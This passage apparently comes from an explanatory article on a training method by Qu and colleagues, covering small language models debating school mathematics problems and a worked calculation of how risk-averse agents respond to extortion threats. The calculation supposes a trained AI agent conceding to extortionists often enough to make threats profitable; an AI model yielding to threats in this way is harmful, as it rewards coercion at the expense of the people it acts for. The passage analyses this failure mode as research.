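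Qu and colleagues also trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems by debating each other. In one pairing of models that had trained separately, both gave the right answer 84.8% of the time with the new method and 71.1% with ordinary training. Five other pairings improved by smaller amounts. When the partner was an untrained model from another family, the trained models' own accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

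The method could make an agent worse at refusing threats, because the worst version of an extortionist is one that carries them out. Suppose extortionists punish one refusal in five. With the earlier payoffs, refusing costs the agent 1.2 on average and conceding costs 4, so an ordinary agent should refuse every time. If a risk-averse agent refuses with probability *x*, the adversary multiplies the odds of punishment by e^(6τ*x*). Refusing more often stops being worthwhile when the chance of punishment reaches 2/3. The odds have then risen from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, a factor of 8, so the agent's best refusal rate is

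*x* = ln 8 / (6τ), or about 0.35/τ,

up to a maximum of 1. The agent refuses 69% of threats when τ is 0.5 and only 35% when τ is 1. In both cases, it concedes often enough to make extortion profitable. Qu and colleagues used values of τ from 0.01 to 10, but the effect of a given value depends on the size of the rewards.

This calculation covers only a single encounter. A developer could also count the reward from later encounters, in which adaptive extortionists would have stopped making threats. But the adversary could then imitate extortionists that never give up, and the agent might still learn to pay.
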